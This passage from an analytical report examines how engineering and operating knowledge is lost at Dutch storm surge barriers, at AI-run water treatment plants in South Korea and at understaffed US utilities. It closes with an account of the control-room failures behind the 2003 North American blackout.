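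In 2003, for example, a team from several organisations redesigned the lubrication of the ball joints on which the Maeslant gates turn. At some point engineers also fitted synthetic pads in the joints, cutting precise recesses into the steel shell in a very small space not designed for such work. The joints are due for major maintenance in 2028 and 2029, according to a market consultation by Rijkswaterstaat (2025), and the job includes replacing the pads, again with little room and little time. The maintenance will start 25 years after the redesign, which is about three and a half times as long as the average employee stays.

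### Why the apprenticeships fell short

Consultants first recommended a master-apprentice programme for the barriers in 2006, and the barrier teams have since run several apprenticeships. Most of the first engineers to complete one left for management posts or other employers. More recent apprentices learned a good deal but did not reach the level of the designers. Participants said that most of the barrier's engineering knowledge was never used during an apprenticeship, because many problems arise only about once in thirty years. The retired engineers also believe that the people they mentored have forgotten much of what they learned, after years without using it.

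Better pay or a technical career path might have kept the first group, but the later apprentices would still have had nothing to redesign. They had little chance to propose a change, have an expert find what was wrong with it, and try again. Engineering judgement, such as knowing whether a proposed project has sensible boundaries or a realistic schedule, is largely tacit and depends on this kind of practice.

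Military surgeons have a similar problem. Kamps and colleagues cite research showing that British army surgery improved during wars and tended to decline in peacetime, when gunshot and shrapnel wounds were rare. Sweden now sends its army surgeons to South Africa, where they see more gunshot wounds. Barrier engineers could likewise work on a new barrier abroad, which would probably improve their general judgement but would teach them much less about Maeslant, because no other country has a Maeslant barrier.

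Rijkswaterstaat has relied instead on the original designers. At the Eastern Scheldt, they stayed on as employees after construction. The Maeslant barrier's experts left with the private consortium that built it, and the agency hired them back when the first technical problems arose. The designers have since defined redesign projects, assessed proposals and explained odd behaviour that nobody else could. They can do this because they designed the barriers, the only task that teaches an engineer the whole design. The arrangement can't last much longer, since a designer who was 35 when the Maeslant barrier opened in 1997 turned 64 in 2026.

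### Ninety-two open questions about the software

In 2020 Rijkswaterstaat started a project called BEST2DO to replace BesL, the control system that moves the Maeslant gates in and out of their docks, and the control system of the Hartel barrier. The budget was 32 million euros, including 15 years of maintenance. The hardware was nearing the end of its life, and the agency thought the software was too, because new hardware and new security rules would require changes to it. The Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, a council that reviews government IT projects, examined the plan in 2023 and called it unnecessarily risky.

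The council found no technical need to replace the software. Staff and suppliers were happy with it, and it had caused none of the roughly 2,100 incidents mentioned earlier. Yet Rijkswaterstaat had never examined the option of keeping it. The council attributed this to the agency giving more weight to its standard purchasing rules than to the reliability of these particular barriers.

The plan also required a new supplier to reproduce software that nobody could fully describe. After modernising parts of the software in 2011, the agency had decided to open the next replacement to companies across Europe. Outsiders could compete fairly only if they knew what the existing software did, and the documentation was inadequate, so the agency commissioned a reconstruction of the software's functions. The reconstruction left 15 questions about the Hartel system and 77 about BesL that nobody could answer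 from the 2011 documents. The answers were in the program code, but after more than a year it was still unclear which parts of the BesL code Rijkswaterstaat was allowed to give to a new supplier.

There were also three inconsistent descriptions of how the systems worked: the running software, the reconstruction, and an automated test environment that its builders had not based on the reconstruction. The council warned that new software could behave differently from the old without the tests detecting it. An experienced engineer would normally recognise a wrong result even when the test passed, but the council expected both the agency and its new supplier to have limited knowledge of the software.

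It advised Rijkswaterstaat to keep the software and move it to new hardware, unless further analysis showed that the software was not reliable enough. It also advised the agency to obtain the code and the rights to use it, and to make the design, software and tests consistent with each other.

The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Twelve years of monthly tests make 144 runs, and by a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of runs), 144 runs without a failure put the software's failure rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. That bound is twice the legal limit for the whole Maeslant barrier. The council could also obtain only a small part of the log files. It assumed that 25 years of use had exposed any remaining errors, which is doubtful for errors that only a rare combination of faults would trigger. But new software would have no record, so I think the advice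 was right on the evidence available.

### What Rijkswaterstaat decided

The agency accepted the advice within weeks. An internal note, *Advies AcICT Best2Do* (Rijkswaterstaat, 2023), records that the agency broke off the tender and would reimburse the bidders' costs. In a letter of 22 August 2023, *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2023* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2023), the minister told parliament that the existing software would move to new hardware. The letter also announced a new and better prepared tender, so the decision was a postponement.

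BesW, the larger of the Maeslant control systems, was not part of BEST2DO, and its history supports the council's caution. Its renovation was completed in 2012, but two years later it emerged that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate the renovated system's reliability, according to a 2019 letter from the minister, *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2019* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2019). Rijkswaterstaat began a redesign in 2016, restarted it in 2019, and aimed to finish before the 2021–22 storm season. In *BESW 2030* (Rijkswaterstaat, 2025), a briefing for potential suppliers, the agency acknowledged that it still had no new system, that several types of contract had failed, and that the necessary knowledge was very scarce in both the agency and the market.

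To make up for some of the delay, the agency hired two extra members for the barrier's operational team from its maintenance contractor in September 2023, for two storm seasons. According to the contract notice, *Aankondiging van een wijziging meerjarig onderhoud van de stormvloedkeringen Maeslantkering en Hartelkering* (Rijkswaterstaat, 2023), they were needed because the late BesW upgrade had increased the barrier's probability of failure. The contract cost just under 25,000 euros and was in force when the barrier closed for storm Pia that December. A shortage of design expertise had thus made the barrier more dependent on operating expertise. The contract was good value, but two more people on site can't answer questions about the design.

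The agency now wants a new BesW by 2030. *Verslag 2e Marktconsultatie project BESW* (Rijkswaterstaat, 2025) says that the tender was postponed from February to September 2026, partly to take account of another review by the council. The minister sent that review to parliament on 18 September 2026, with the letter *Resultaten Onderzoek Adviescollege ICT-toetsing naar vervanging BESW* (1848.nl, 2026). The existing design documents are still a problem. The agency told bidders that they are partly incomplete or contradictory, and asked how they would deal with this. *Terugkoppeling Schriftelijke Marktconsultatie II project BESW* (Rijkswaterstaat, 2026) reports that several companies responded by asking to see the existing code, and that some suggested migrating the system instead of rebuilding it entirely. Migration may be harder here than for BesL. Rijkswaterstaat says that it can't replace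 BesW one for one, that the system doesn't meet legal requirements for machine safety and cybersecurity, and that it is so hard to maintain that improvements don't get made.

Keeping old software also has a drawback that the council did not discuss. If engineers acquire deep knowledge mainly through redesigns, they lose a chance to learn each time the agency avoids one. The council's other recommendation, to settle 92 open questions, partly makes up for this. To settle them, engineers have to read the code, work out why it does what it does, and check the answer against the real barrier, all of which they can do without putting a closure at risk.

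### The case for outsourcing

Rijkswaterstaat has outsourced more and more of its engineering since the 1990s, and in 2004 it adopted the principle of "market unless", which leaves work to companies unless there is a reason not to. Most participants in the Kamps study think the present level of outsourcing contributes to the loss of knowledge. Several would prefer the agency to be able to do every task itself and hire companies only for extra capacity.

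The agency had good reasons for its policy. Its six barriers are all different, and it could not keep a specialist in ball joints or industrial software busy on them. A company with many clients can give such specialists enough work to stay in practice. The results have also been respectable. Teams from the agency and outside firms redesigned the ball-joint lubrication, dealt with deep scour pits in the seabed at the Eastern Scheldt in 2015, and updated that barrier's reliability assessment in 2023, all to the client's satisfaction. Employing engineers does not guarantee that they stay, as the seven-year average shows, and a supplier can stay longer. According to Computable, the BOS maintenance contract that runs until 2028 extends an agreement from 1998, which makes thirty years with one supplier.

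Outsourcing works less well for knowledge of the whole barrier, because no other client needs it and companies have little reason to maintain it between jobs. The work is also divided, as the main maintenance contract covers repairs, spare parts and support for the operational team but excludes all four control systems, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Factsheet zaak id 31177807 meerjarig onderhoud stormvloedkeringen Maeslantkering en Hartelkering*. Project teams also break up. The group that worked on the scour pits dispersed, and nobody put its knowledge to further use.

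Much of the trouble with BEST2DO came from changing suppliers rather than from relying on one. An existing supplier can work with knowledge it never wrote down, but a competitor needs that knowledge in writing, and Rijkswaterstaat discovered how much was missing only when it tried to document it. Staying with the same company avoids this problem but leaves the agency dependent on it. The question of who may use the BesL code, which is prone to dispute, illustrates this dependence. For subsystems that need frequent replacement, Rijkswaterstaat has moved from one-off purchases to long-term partnerships, which seems a sensible compromise.

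Even companies that would profit from outsourcing want a knowledgeable client. In the first consultation on BesW, they listed the knowledge gap between Rijkswaterstaat and its suppliers among the main risks and asked for stable staffing at the agency, according to *Terugkoppeling Resultaat Marktconsultatie I* (Rijkswaterstaat, 2025).

### Simulators and the digital twin

If real redesigns are too rare, engineers might practise on a simulated barrier. The council advised Rijkswaterstaat to turn its test environment into a full simulator that can also reproduce exceptional fault messages. Operators could use it to practise handling faults too dangerous to create on the real gates. Design engineers could use it to try out changes, if it behaves like the real barrier.

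A more ambitious version is a digital twin, a software replica that uses data from a physical system to simulate it. In *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman describe a prototype for the Maeslant barrier that Rijkswaterstaat developed with Delft University of Technology and the engineering firm Aveco de Bondt. It shows a closure in 3D, either replayed from measurements or simulated. The user can make a gate transparent to watch it fill with water, while arrows show the forces on it. Models of the water forces, the pumps and the reliability of the closure underlie the animation. A real closure yields 6,400 measured parameters, of which the prototype uses a small selection, mainly water levels, pump power and the position of the gate.

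The developers tested the twin with a broad group of potential users within Rijkswaterstaat. Most were enthusiastic, especially about replaying past closures and explaining the forces to new colleagues, but the hands-on technicians were more hesitant. A rough business case suggested that a full version would pay for itself within five years. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Project participants wrote the article, which omits the number of testers and reports what users thought of the twin without measuring what they learned from it. The technicians' hesitation also deserves attention, because they know best where the real barrier differs from the drawings.

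A digital twin can show how a gate tilts as it sinks, but not why the designers accepted that much tilt. Kamps and colleagues point out that building and updating a twin requires a thorough knowledge of the engineering, which gives people a reason to use that knowledge between redesigns. On this view, the agency should have its own engineers build the twin alongside the remaining designers. If it buys a finished one, it misses most of the learning. The agency also has to keep the twin consistent with the barrier, or it will have a fourth description to reconcile with the other three.

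The prototype itself has already run into a continuity problem. When a company mentioned a digital twin from Delft at the BesW consultation in November 2025, Rijkswaterstaat's representatives did not know of it, according to the agency's report of the meeting. This was presumably the twin that Rijkswaterstaat had helped to build and had tested on its staff. The representatives promised to look into it and said they planned to develop a digital twin for testing the new system.

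### Bringing some of the work back

Kamps and colleagues recommend bringing only some outsourced tasks back in-house: those that involve unique components or an understanding of the whole barrier, since engineers learn the most from these. For long-lived but self-contained subsystems, they rely more on careful documentation, including the assumptions and design choices. They also advise putting more people on a difficult project than it needs, because some will leave. Rijkswaterstaat has meanwhile set up a design team in which young engineers can work on demanding assignments.

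The extra places cost money, and an agency short of engineers may struggle to fill them. The shortage has already contributed to several postponements of maintenance. Bringing work in-house will preserve little knowledge if the people who do it leave after seven years, so keeping them matters at least as much as who employs them.

The next few years offer an unusually good opportunity to pass on design knowledge, because the BesW replacement is due by 2030, the ball joints are due in 2028 and 2029, and a few of the original designers are still available. The new BesW has to last at least 15 years, so it may need replacing around 2045. An engineer who works on it in 2028 at age 30 will be 47 by then, and could work on both replacements only by staying at the barrier more than twice as long as the current average.

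## Water treatment plants: AI operation in South Korea and operator shortages in the United States

Operators of drinking-water plants get far more practice than storm surge barrier engineers, who lose skills because redesigns are so rare. The incoming water changes with the weather, so operators have to keep adjusting the treatment. K-water, South Korea's state water corporation, has given much of this work to AI at more than 40 plants. Many experienced operators at American utilities are close to retirement, which gives those utilities a different reason to be interested in AI.

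### Setting a coagulant dose by hand

River and reservoir water contains clay, algae and other particles too fine to settle by themselves. Operators add a coagulant, a chemical that makes the particles clump so they sink or get caught in a filter. Too little coagulant leaves the water cloudy, while too much wastes chemicals and produces extra sludge.

*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, a presentation by K-water employee Shin (2025), describes how operators set the coagulant dose without AI. They check the raw water, run a laboratory test, compare the result with a reference table of past cases, and choose a dose. Later they check the water again and adjust the dose. The usual laboratory test at waterworks is a jar test, in which staff add different amounts of coagulant to several jars of raw water, stir them, and see which clears best. Shin says operators take more than 30 minutes to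 respond to a sudden change in the water.

The table and the test result are explicit knowledge, but knowing how far to trust them is largely tacit. When a river is turning muddy after a storm, the operator has to judge whether the water now arriving needs more coagulant, because the jars contain water from half an hour ago. The dose also affects later stages of treatment. Shin's slides list such effects between processes, and operators' own experience, among the things operators weigh.

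### How the AI at Hwaseong sets it

K-water developed its system at the Hwaseong plant, in the province around Seoul, and completed a pilot there in April 2022. Sensors measure the raw water's temperature, acidity, turbidity (cloudiness) and electrical conductivity, which rises with dissolved salts. Software assigns the water to one of ten types, such as normal, very cloudy, affected by heavy rain, or full of algae. A model for that type predicts a suitable coagulant dose. The system sets the dosing equipment accordingly, then monitors the water quality and corrects the dose. Across the plant, the models make new predictions every one to five minutes. Coagulant dosing is part of one of the eight processes the AI controls, which also include filtration and disinfection.

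The models learn from one to three years of operating and experimental data. Shin lists several standard machine-learning methods. The simplest, k-nearest neighbours, finds the past occasions when conditions were most like the present and averages what happened then. In a hypothetical example, if the plant used 21, 23 and 25 milligrams of coagulant per litre on the three most similar occasions, the method would predict 23.

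If operators chose the recorded doses, as seems likely for the early data, the AI partly copies their judgment. K-water promotes it this way in *K-water AI-first Strategy* (Park, 2025), which describes AI that learns on-site experience as "The Moment Facilities Become Veterans". But the data, like ordinary SCADA logs, leave out the operators' reasons. Once the AI sets the doses, new records mostly contain doses it set, so retraining on them adds little new human judgment.

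Unusual water is a harder test for the AI because its nearest-neighbour method always relies on the closest matches in its data, even if none is very close. It would therefore give a dose for water polluted by an industrial spill unlike anything in the data, unless its designers had added a check for unfamiliar conditions. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study by the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, claims that the system eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises. The AI may well find the right dose faster than people after ordinary heavy rain, since it reacts in minutes and its data include plenty of rain. But three years of data are not much to go on for a once-in-twenty-years flood, and the case study reports no test under such conditions.

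### What the operators can still decide

Shin's diagram of the new dosing procedure has no step at which an operator approves a dose. Members of a training network of Asian water utilities visited Hwaseong in October 2024, and the network's newsletter describes human involvement in the dosing rates as minimal (A1-HRD, 2025). For dosing, the operators there seem closer to a standby team than to human verifiers.

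Operators at other plants may have more say. MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* (2026), an announcement by a company that supplies AI software to K-water, calls the AI's outputs "recommendations". It says operators have had trouble understanding the reasoning behind them, which has limited trust and adoption. Limited adoption implies that some operators can and do decline to use the AI. *마키나락스, 수돗물 생산 현장에 생성형 AI 심는다* (이, 2026), a trade press article, similarly reports that operators could not easily check the grounds for the AI's decisions. MakinaRocks profits from solving this problem, but it has little reason to invent it, since doing so would embarrass a customer.

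K-water has hired the company for a pilot project in which a language model explains the AI's decisions in ordinary language and finds relevant passages in manuals and diagnostic reports. The system also shows how much each measurement contributed to a prediction, which could expose some errors. For example, if a high dose is based almost entirely on the turbidity reading, an operator can check the turbidity sensor. But the contributions only show how the model reached the dose, not whether it suits that day's water, and operators who no longer set doses will find that harder to judge. A fluent explanation might even increase automation bias.

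The AI won't miss a dose change in the middle of the night, but human error is still possible, despite the promise of "zero human error" in Shin's slides. People still install and calibrate the AI's sensors, choose its training data and maintain the dosing pumps. Their mistakes can be harder to notice than a wrong dose, because the AI will keep acting on a faulty reading every few minutes.

### Twenty-five employees and a 78% gain

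Despite its automation, Hwaseong still has people on shift. A1-HRD reports that the plant has 25 employees working two shifts in teams of four. If each shift lasts 12 hours and one team is always present, four teams can cover the week at 42 hours each. That would take 16 employees and leave nine for other work. The newsletter's numbers call for some caution, however, because it also says that the plant serves about 7,000 people. That must be a mistake, since the plant's capacity of 260,000 cubic metres a day would come to 37 cubic metres per person.

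The Blue Dot Network reports a 78% gain in labour efficiency at Hwaseong. If this means water treated per employee, and the plant treats as much water as before, it would once have needed about 44 people (25 × 1.78 = 44.5). But the case study gives no earlier headcount and does not define labour efficiency, which could also refer to the time particular tasks take. The figure therefore does not show whether K-water cut jobs at Hwaseong.

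The chemical and electricity savings are easier to compare, because other Korean systems do similar work. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes a system from KICT, a Korean civil engineering research institute, that predicts the coagulant dose every hour and tests each prediction in a digital twin of the plant before applying it. The city of Daejeon has used AI to set the coagulant dose at its Wolpyeong plant since May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. K-water reports its own results on its web page *AI Water Treatment Plant*.

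| System | Chemicals | Electricity | Basis of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-water's AI plants, according to K-water | Costs down more than 4% | Costs down more than 5% | Owner's figure, no baseline given |
| Hwaseong, according to Blue Dot Network | Use down 14% | Use down 10% | Certifier's case study, no baseline given |
| KICT's system, according to Asia Business Daily | Use down 6.88% | Not given | 12-week official verification against previous methods |
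| Daejeon, according to Asia Business Daily | Coagulant use down about 5% | Not given | Expected by the city |

Only the KICT figure has both a stated comparison and an outside check, and that check lasted 12 weeks, too short to include every season. The Blue Dot figure of 14% is more than three times what K-water reported for chemical costs. Hwaseong may have improved since the pilot, or the two figures may cover different chemicals. On this evidence, it is reasonable to expect a saving of around 5% at a plant that was already well run.

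Shin puts the total saving across K-water's plants at $6.79 million a year, though other slides in the same presentation give $6.65 million and $6.76 million. The whole programme, including the pilot, cost $34.6 million, so it would pay for itself in about five years. The Blue Dot Network gives nearly the same saving in Korean won but calls it a projection for 43 plants, so K-water may not have measured all of it.

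Chemicals account for only $1.94 million of that total, and electricity for $1.44 million. Cheaper inspections account for the largest share, $3.15 million. K-water has fitted vibration sensors to pumps and motors, and software uses their data to detect misaligned shafts, worn bearings and other faults. This replaces some of the checks that workers used to make on foot, and probably finds some faults earlier. But newcomers also learn a plant by making those rounds, and without them they may know the machines only through the monitoring software.

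The South Korean government spent more than 60 billion won on smart-plant pilot projects at 17 sewage plants without setting performance criteria, according to an article in the newspaper Segye Ilbo (김, 2026, *600억 스마트 하수처리장, 성능기준 없었다…5곳은 전기·약품 더 써*). Five of the 17 plants used more electricity or chemicals during the project than before. These were not K-water's drinking-water plants, but the lack of criteria makes it hard to know what the public got for its money.

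K-water retrains its staff. *Devising HRD for Digital Transformation In Waterworks* (2024), a presentation by its training institute, includes a course on AI plants. The institute runs 286 courses and counts 14,450 trainees, but these totals cover the whole corporation and don't show how often Hwaseong's operators practise setting a dose by hand, as they would have to if the AI failed.

### More plants, and robots for the inspections

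K-water planned to equip 43 plants by the end of 2024, and MakinaRocks says that AI now runs at 44. K-water's web page *Water Supply Business* lists 44 AI plants as a goal for 2028, so the page may use a stricter definition of an AI plant or be out of date. K-water has also started to export the technology. It sold its system to a plant in Hanoi in October 2026, six months after a first sale in Ho Chi Minh City, according to the Newspim news agency report *수자원공사, 베트남에 2호 AI 정수장 기술수출...하루 30만톤 수돗물 생산* (김, 2026).

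Korean cities, which run their own waterworks, are also turning to AI. Busan began planning an AI plant at Myeongjang in March 2026 and expects to finish it in 2029 and cut operating costs by about 5%. In Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026), the mayor justifies the project by citing rising electricity costs and "the retirement of experienced operational personnel". Shin likewise cites South Korea's falling birth rate and regional depopulation as reasons for AI plants.

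K-water also wants to automate more of the physical work. Park's strategy is to expand unmanned operation in steps using "physical AI", meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world. In January 2026 the corporation exhibited an autonomous robot at the CES technology fair in Las Vegas, according to Financial News (2026). In November it agreed with the telecoms company KT to cooperate on physical AI for water management, according to 이데일리's *KT, 수자원공사와 ‘물관리 피지컬 AI’ 구축 맞손* (2026). These steps fall far short of having robots patrol 44 plants, but they clearly show K-water's direction. Vibration sensors monitor only the machines they are attached to, and a mobile robot could take over much of the rest of an inspection round.

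Robots are useful in places that are dangerous for people, such as rooms that contain chlorine or ozone. But if they take over every round, the standby team will have to repair machines it seldom sees.

### Retirements in American water utilities

Leaders of the American Water Works Association (AWWA) have visited Hwaseong, but much of the American discussion is about a more basic problem, the supply of experienced operators. *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?* (Karl, 2026) cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that roughly a third of water operators will be eligible to retire within the next decade. *The Augmented Operator* (Dhanasekar, Meeker and Karmous-Edwards, 2026) gives a figure of 30–50% for the whole utility workforce, citing a 2018 paper. The AWWA survey mentioned in the first section found that 21% of employees could retire within five years.

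These retirement figures alone don't prove that there is a crisis. If careers last 30 years and employees' ages are evenly spread, it is normal for a third of the workforce to retire every decade, and some people who are eligible to retire will stay on. Whether there is a crisis depends on whether utilities can hire successors and train them in time.

The length of the training is an obstacle. One utility president told Karl that new operators needed about five years to meet the utility's experience requirements, and asked whether they could do it in three months. If five years is realistic, the successor to someone who leaves at the end of 2031 has to start now, and the utility has to pay two people for one post until then. This will be hardest for small utilities, since one with two operators would have to increase its operating staff by half.

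A licensed operator may still lack essential knowledge of a particular system. In 2003, Karl had recently obtained an operator-in-training licence when a homeowner rang a small utility's emergency number at night to report a roaring noise. A tank was overflowing because its level sensor had drifted and the pumps that filled it never shut off. The control system had raised an alarm, but nobody was watching the screen. Karl understood the danger but didn't know how low the water could safely get with the pumps off. The tank also had to maintain pressure in the pipes and hold a reserve for fighting fires. The construction documents did not explain the operating levels, the operations manager was also new, and the people who knew had left. Karl and the manager set a temporary limit, and engineers then spent more than six weeks working out the proper one.

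The case helps show when a site can run unattended. The utility could have fixed two of the faults cheaply by having the alarm stop the pumps and send a message to someone's phone. But a message only helps if the person who receives it knows what to do, and working that out took six weeks of engineering. Switching everything off is often the safest response, but even then someone has to know how long the water left in the tank will last the town.

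### Recording what operators know

Karl gives two more examples of missing knowledge. In the first, customers complained about dirty water, and staff had to open hydrants to flush the pipes. Opening the wrong hydrant could spread the problem for days instead of limiting it to hours. A senior operator knew which one to open and explained it at a meeting, but nobody wrote it down. In the second, a gate at a sewage plant failed, and the operator on duty could not stop sewage from bypassing treatment and reaching the ocean. A more experienced colleague arrived and closed the gate with its backup hydraulic controls. The written procedure covered those controls, but the operator on duty had not found it in time.

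The second case is a search problem that software linking an alarm to the right page of the manual could plausibly solve. The hydrant case is harder, because someone first has to get the veteran to explain the choice. Karl advises against asking veterans to write down everything they know, since they often don't realise how much of it has become instinctive. He would start with one recurring alarm and ask what the veteran notices first, what would change their mind, and what they would never do. A second operator would then check the answer, and a newer one would try it out.

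This approach would have caught the hydrant sequence. It would help less with more tacit skills, such as recognising the faint conductivity spike described in the first section.

Some utilities already use language models to store such knowledge. The town of Carlton, Georgia, and The Water Tower, a nonprofit water innovation centre, built a chatbot called "WWJD - Chlorine", modelled on an experienced rural water engineer named Jerry. Its makers interviewed him at length and added regulations, research, procedures and case studies. Operators of small systems can ask it about chlorine doses, seasonal changes and faulty equipment. Houston has built WaterGPT, a language model that runs on the city's own computers and holds regulations, planning documents and operating data. The town of Victoria, Virginia, uses a simpler tool that reads photographs of handwritten water-quality logs and enters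 the numbers into a spreadsheet. Staff used to retype the numbers every month, and they probably lose little by no longer doing so.

The argument for a tool like the Jerry chatbot is strongest for an operator who works alone in a small town and has no senior colleague to ask. Even so, the operator has to notice a problem before asking about it and describe the water correctly. The chatbot can also give an answer that suits a different kind of system. Karl wants such tools to show the source and date of their advice, and to distinguish verified procedures from one operator's experience and from the machine's inference. He also cites an analysis of 106 experiments to warn that adding AI advice does not automatically improve decisions.

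There is little evidence yet that any of this works. Dhanasekar and colleagues say that the tool in Victoria saves time and reduces errors, but they give no numbers and report no trial of whether operators who consult the chatbot make better decisions. Karl describes tests that a utility could run but reports none of his own. All these writers have a stake in the subject. Karl runs a company that sells software for operators' knowledge, Meeker heads The Water Tower, and Karmous-Edwards is the technical lead of the research project in which the three towns and cities developed their tools. AWWA announced that project only in January 2025, in *Water organizations exploring GenAI best practices for sector* (2025), as a first attempt to understand what generative AI could do for utilities.

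A utility could test the tool fairly without much difficulty. It could give the same simulated faults to two groups of new operators, let only one group use the tool, and compare their answers and response times. A few months later, it could test both groups again without the tool. The second test matters because a chatbot can help an operator through a night shift without teaching them anything, in which case the utility has stored the veteran's knowledge without passing it on to new operators.

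### Replacing judgment and replacing missing staff

K-water gave the AI a task that its operators were present and able to do. The main danger at its plants is therefore deskilling, in which the four people on shift gradually forget how to set a dose. K-water could reduce this danger with little effort. Once a week, an operator could do a jar test, write down a dose, and only then look at the AI's figure. The plant would still use the AI's dose, so a bad guess would do no harm. If the two figures differed widely, the operator would learn something or discover a drifting sensor or a weak model. This is a milder version of the hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended, and it is less effective because operators would see the effect of their dose in a jar but not in the plant.

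When an American utility can't fill an operator post, the alternative to AI is a trainee alone at night, or nobody. An AI system would therefore be an improvement even if it set doses slightly less well than a veteran operator. But the utility has no experienced standby team to take over if the system fails, so the system has to detect its own failures and shut down safely. Hwaseong can probably tolerate a less reliable system because it has people on site.

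The utilities that most need such a system may also be the least able to install one. K-water spent $31.9 million extending its AI beyond the pilot, or about $750,000 per plant. According to its training institute, converting a plant includes improving its remote controls, networks, measuring instruments and data. K-water's models then need at least a year of records to learn from. A small town that still keeps its records on paper, as Victoria did, would have much more work to do before it could use such a system.

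Over time, a shortage of staff and the loss of skills can reinforce each other. Dhanasekar and colleagues describe the operator's job as shifting from tasks such as sampling and inspection to reviewing the AI's output, and call this "an evolution, not a diminishment". That is fair for operators who spent twenty years taking samples, but new recruits lack that experience, and sampling and inspection are the routine tasks on which novices used to learn. A utility that automates these tasks because it can't find recruits will have even fewer people who can check the automation ten years later.

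Busan is in a good position to avoid this. Its AI plant won't be ready until 2029, and some of the experienced operators whose retirement worries the mayor are presumably still at work. Until then, the city could have them record the reason for each unusual dose alongside the dose. That would give the AI better data than K-water's models seem to have had and give new operators explained cases to learn from.

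## Electricity control rooms: blackouts, certified operators and AI advice

An electricity grid can collapse in seconds, whereas a water plant can tolerate a slightly wrong coagulant dose for half an hour. Grids store very little power, so generators have to produce it as customers use it. Automatic devices therefore handle the fastest responses, and control-room operators handle the slower ones. Operators in Ohio had about an hour to prevent the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, but they did not know anything was wrong. Operators in Spain had about a minute to prevent the blackout of 28 April 2025, which was too little time to do so by hand.

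### What operators do and what they leave to machines

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how operators keep generation equal to demand. They plan the output of power stations hour by hour, and software adjusts it in between. If generation falls short, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 60 cycles per second (50 in Europe). A severe drop sets off automatic load shedding, which disconnects blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid.

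Operators also keep the voltage within limits. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the energy that sustains electric and magnetic fields in and around equipment. Most generators have regulators that adjust it automatically. Operators can also raise the voltage by switching on capacitors, which supply reactive power, or lower it by switching on shunt reactors, which absorb it.

Operators also watch how much current each line carries, because a heavily loaded line heats up, stretches and sags towards the ground. If a line short-circuits, protective relays can disconnect it in less than a tenth of a second, before a person could react.

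Human operators mainly have to prepare for the next failure. Under the "N minus 1" rule, the grid must survive the loss of any single line or generator. When one fails, operators work out which further failure would now be worst and have at most 30 minutes to make the grid safe against it. They can change the output of power stations, reroute power by switching lines or, as a last resort, cut off customers. Contingency analysis software simulates the loss of each important component in turn to show them where the grid is vulnerable.

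Choosing a remedy takes experience. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how grid engineers think of possible solutions themselves and check them in a simulation, with little help from automated assistants. Every remedy has a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes to work. For example, if an overloaded line will disconnect at 15:30 and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output, the operators have to decide by 15:18.

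### 14 August 2003: the alarms stop

The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled at 14:14. The control system kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies, but FirstEnergy's own operators received no more alarms and no notice that the alarms had stopped. Bainbridge had warned twenty years earlier that an alarm system could fail without its operators noticing.

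The computer staff received automatic messages when two servers failed, at 14:41 and 14:54. They restarted the first server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked. The operators first told the staff about the missing alarms at 15:42.

The investigators later calculated that at 15:05 the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then a high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected, although it was carrying only 44% of its rated load. A second line hit a tree at 15:32 and a third at 15:41. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines.

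Under the 30-minute rule, the operators had until about 15:35 to make the grid safe again after the first failure. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no evidence in the logs or recordings that they knew about that failure until after the blackout.

FirstEnergy's operators did receive clues by telephone. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility to the south, called at 14:32 to report that a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected, and called again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarm, and so saw no problem. AEP then dismissed its own correct reading as a "fluke". From about 15:35, an operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes, saying in the first call, "I know something ain't right". A tree-trimming crew saw the second line hit a tree but reported the wrong line, which the control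 room could see was still carrying power.

This was an unusual form of automation bias, in which the operators trusted the absence of alarms too much. That absence was also poor evidence that nothing was wrong. FirstEnergy staff told investigators that the alarms had failed before, and one said such failures were not unusual.

The layout of the control room made it harder to put the clues together. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for the lines, and they kept separate handwritten logs. At 13:22, well before the alarms failed, the voltage operator was already calling power plants for help because voltages were "sagging all over the system". The room had no large wall map of the grid to show everyone which lines were out.

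Staff at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region, were also supposed to catch such problems. But MISO's software model did not include the failure of a line in another company's area, so it could not produce a usable picture of the grid until staff corrected it. The first successful analysis came at 15:41. MISO had called FirstEnergy about a possible overload at 15:36, without realising at first that one of the lines they were discussing was already out of service.

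### Could the operators have prevented it?

By about 15:45 the shift supervisor at FirstEnergy was telling a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. The critical failure came at 16:05:57, when another major line, Sammis–Star, disconnected. According to the investigators' simulations, cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have averted the wider blackout. Such a deliberate local blackout would have been well justified, since 1,500 megawatts was only about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost.

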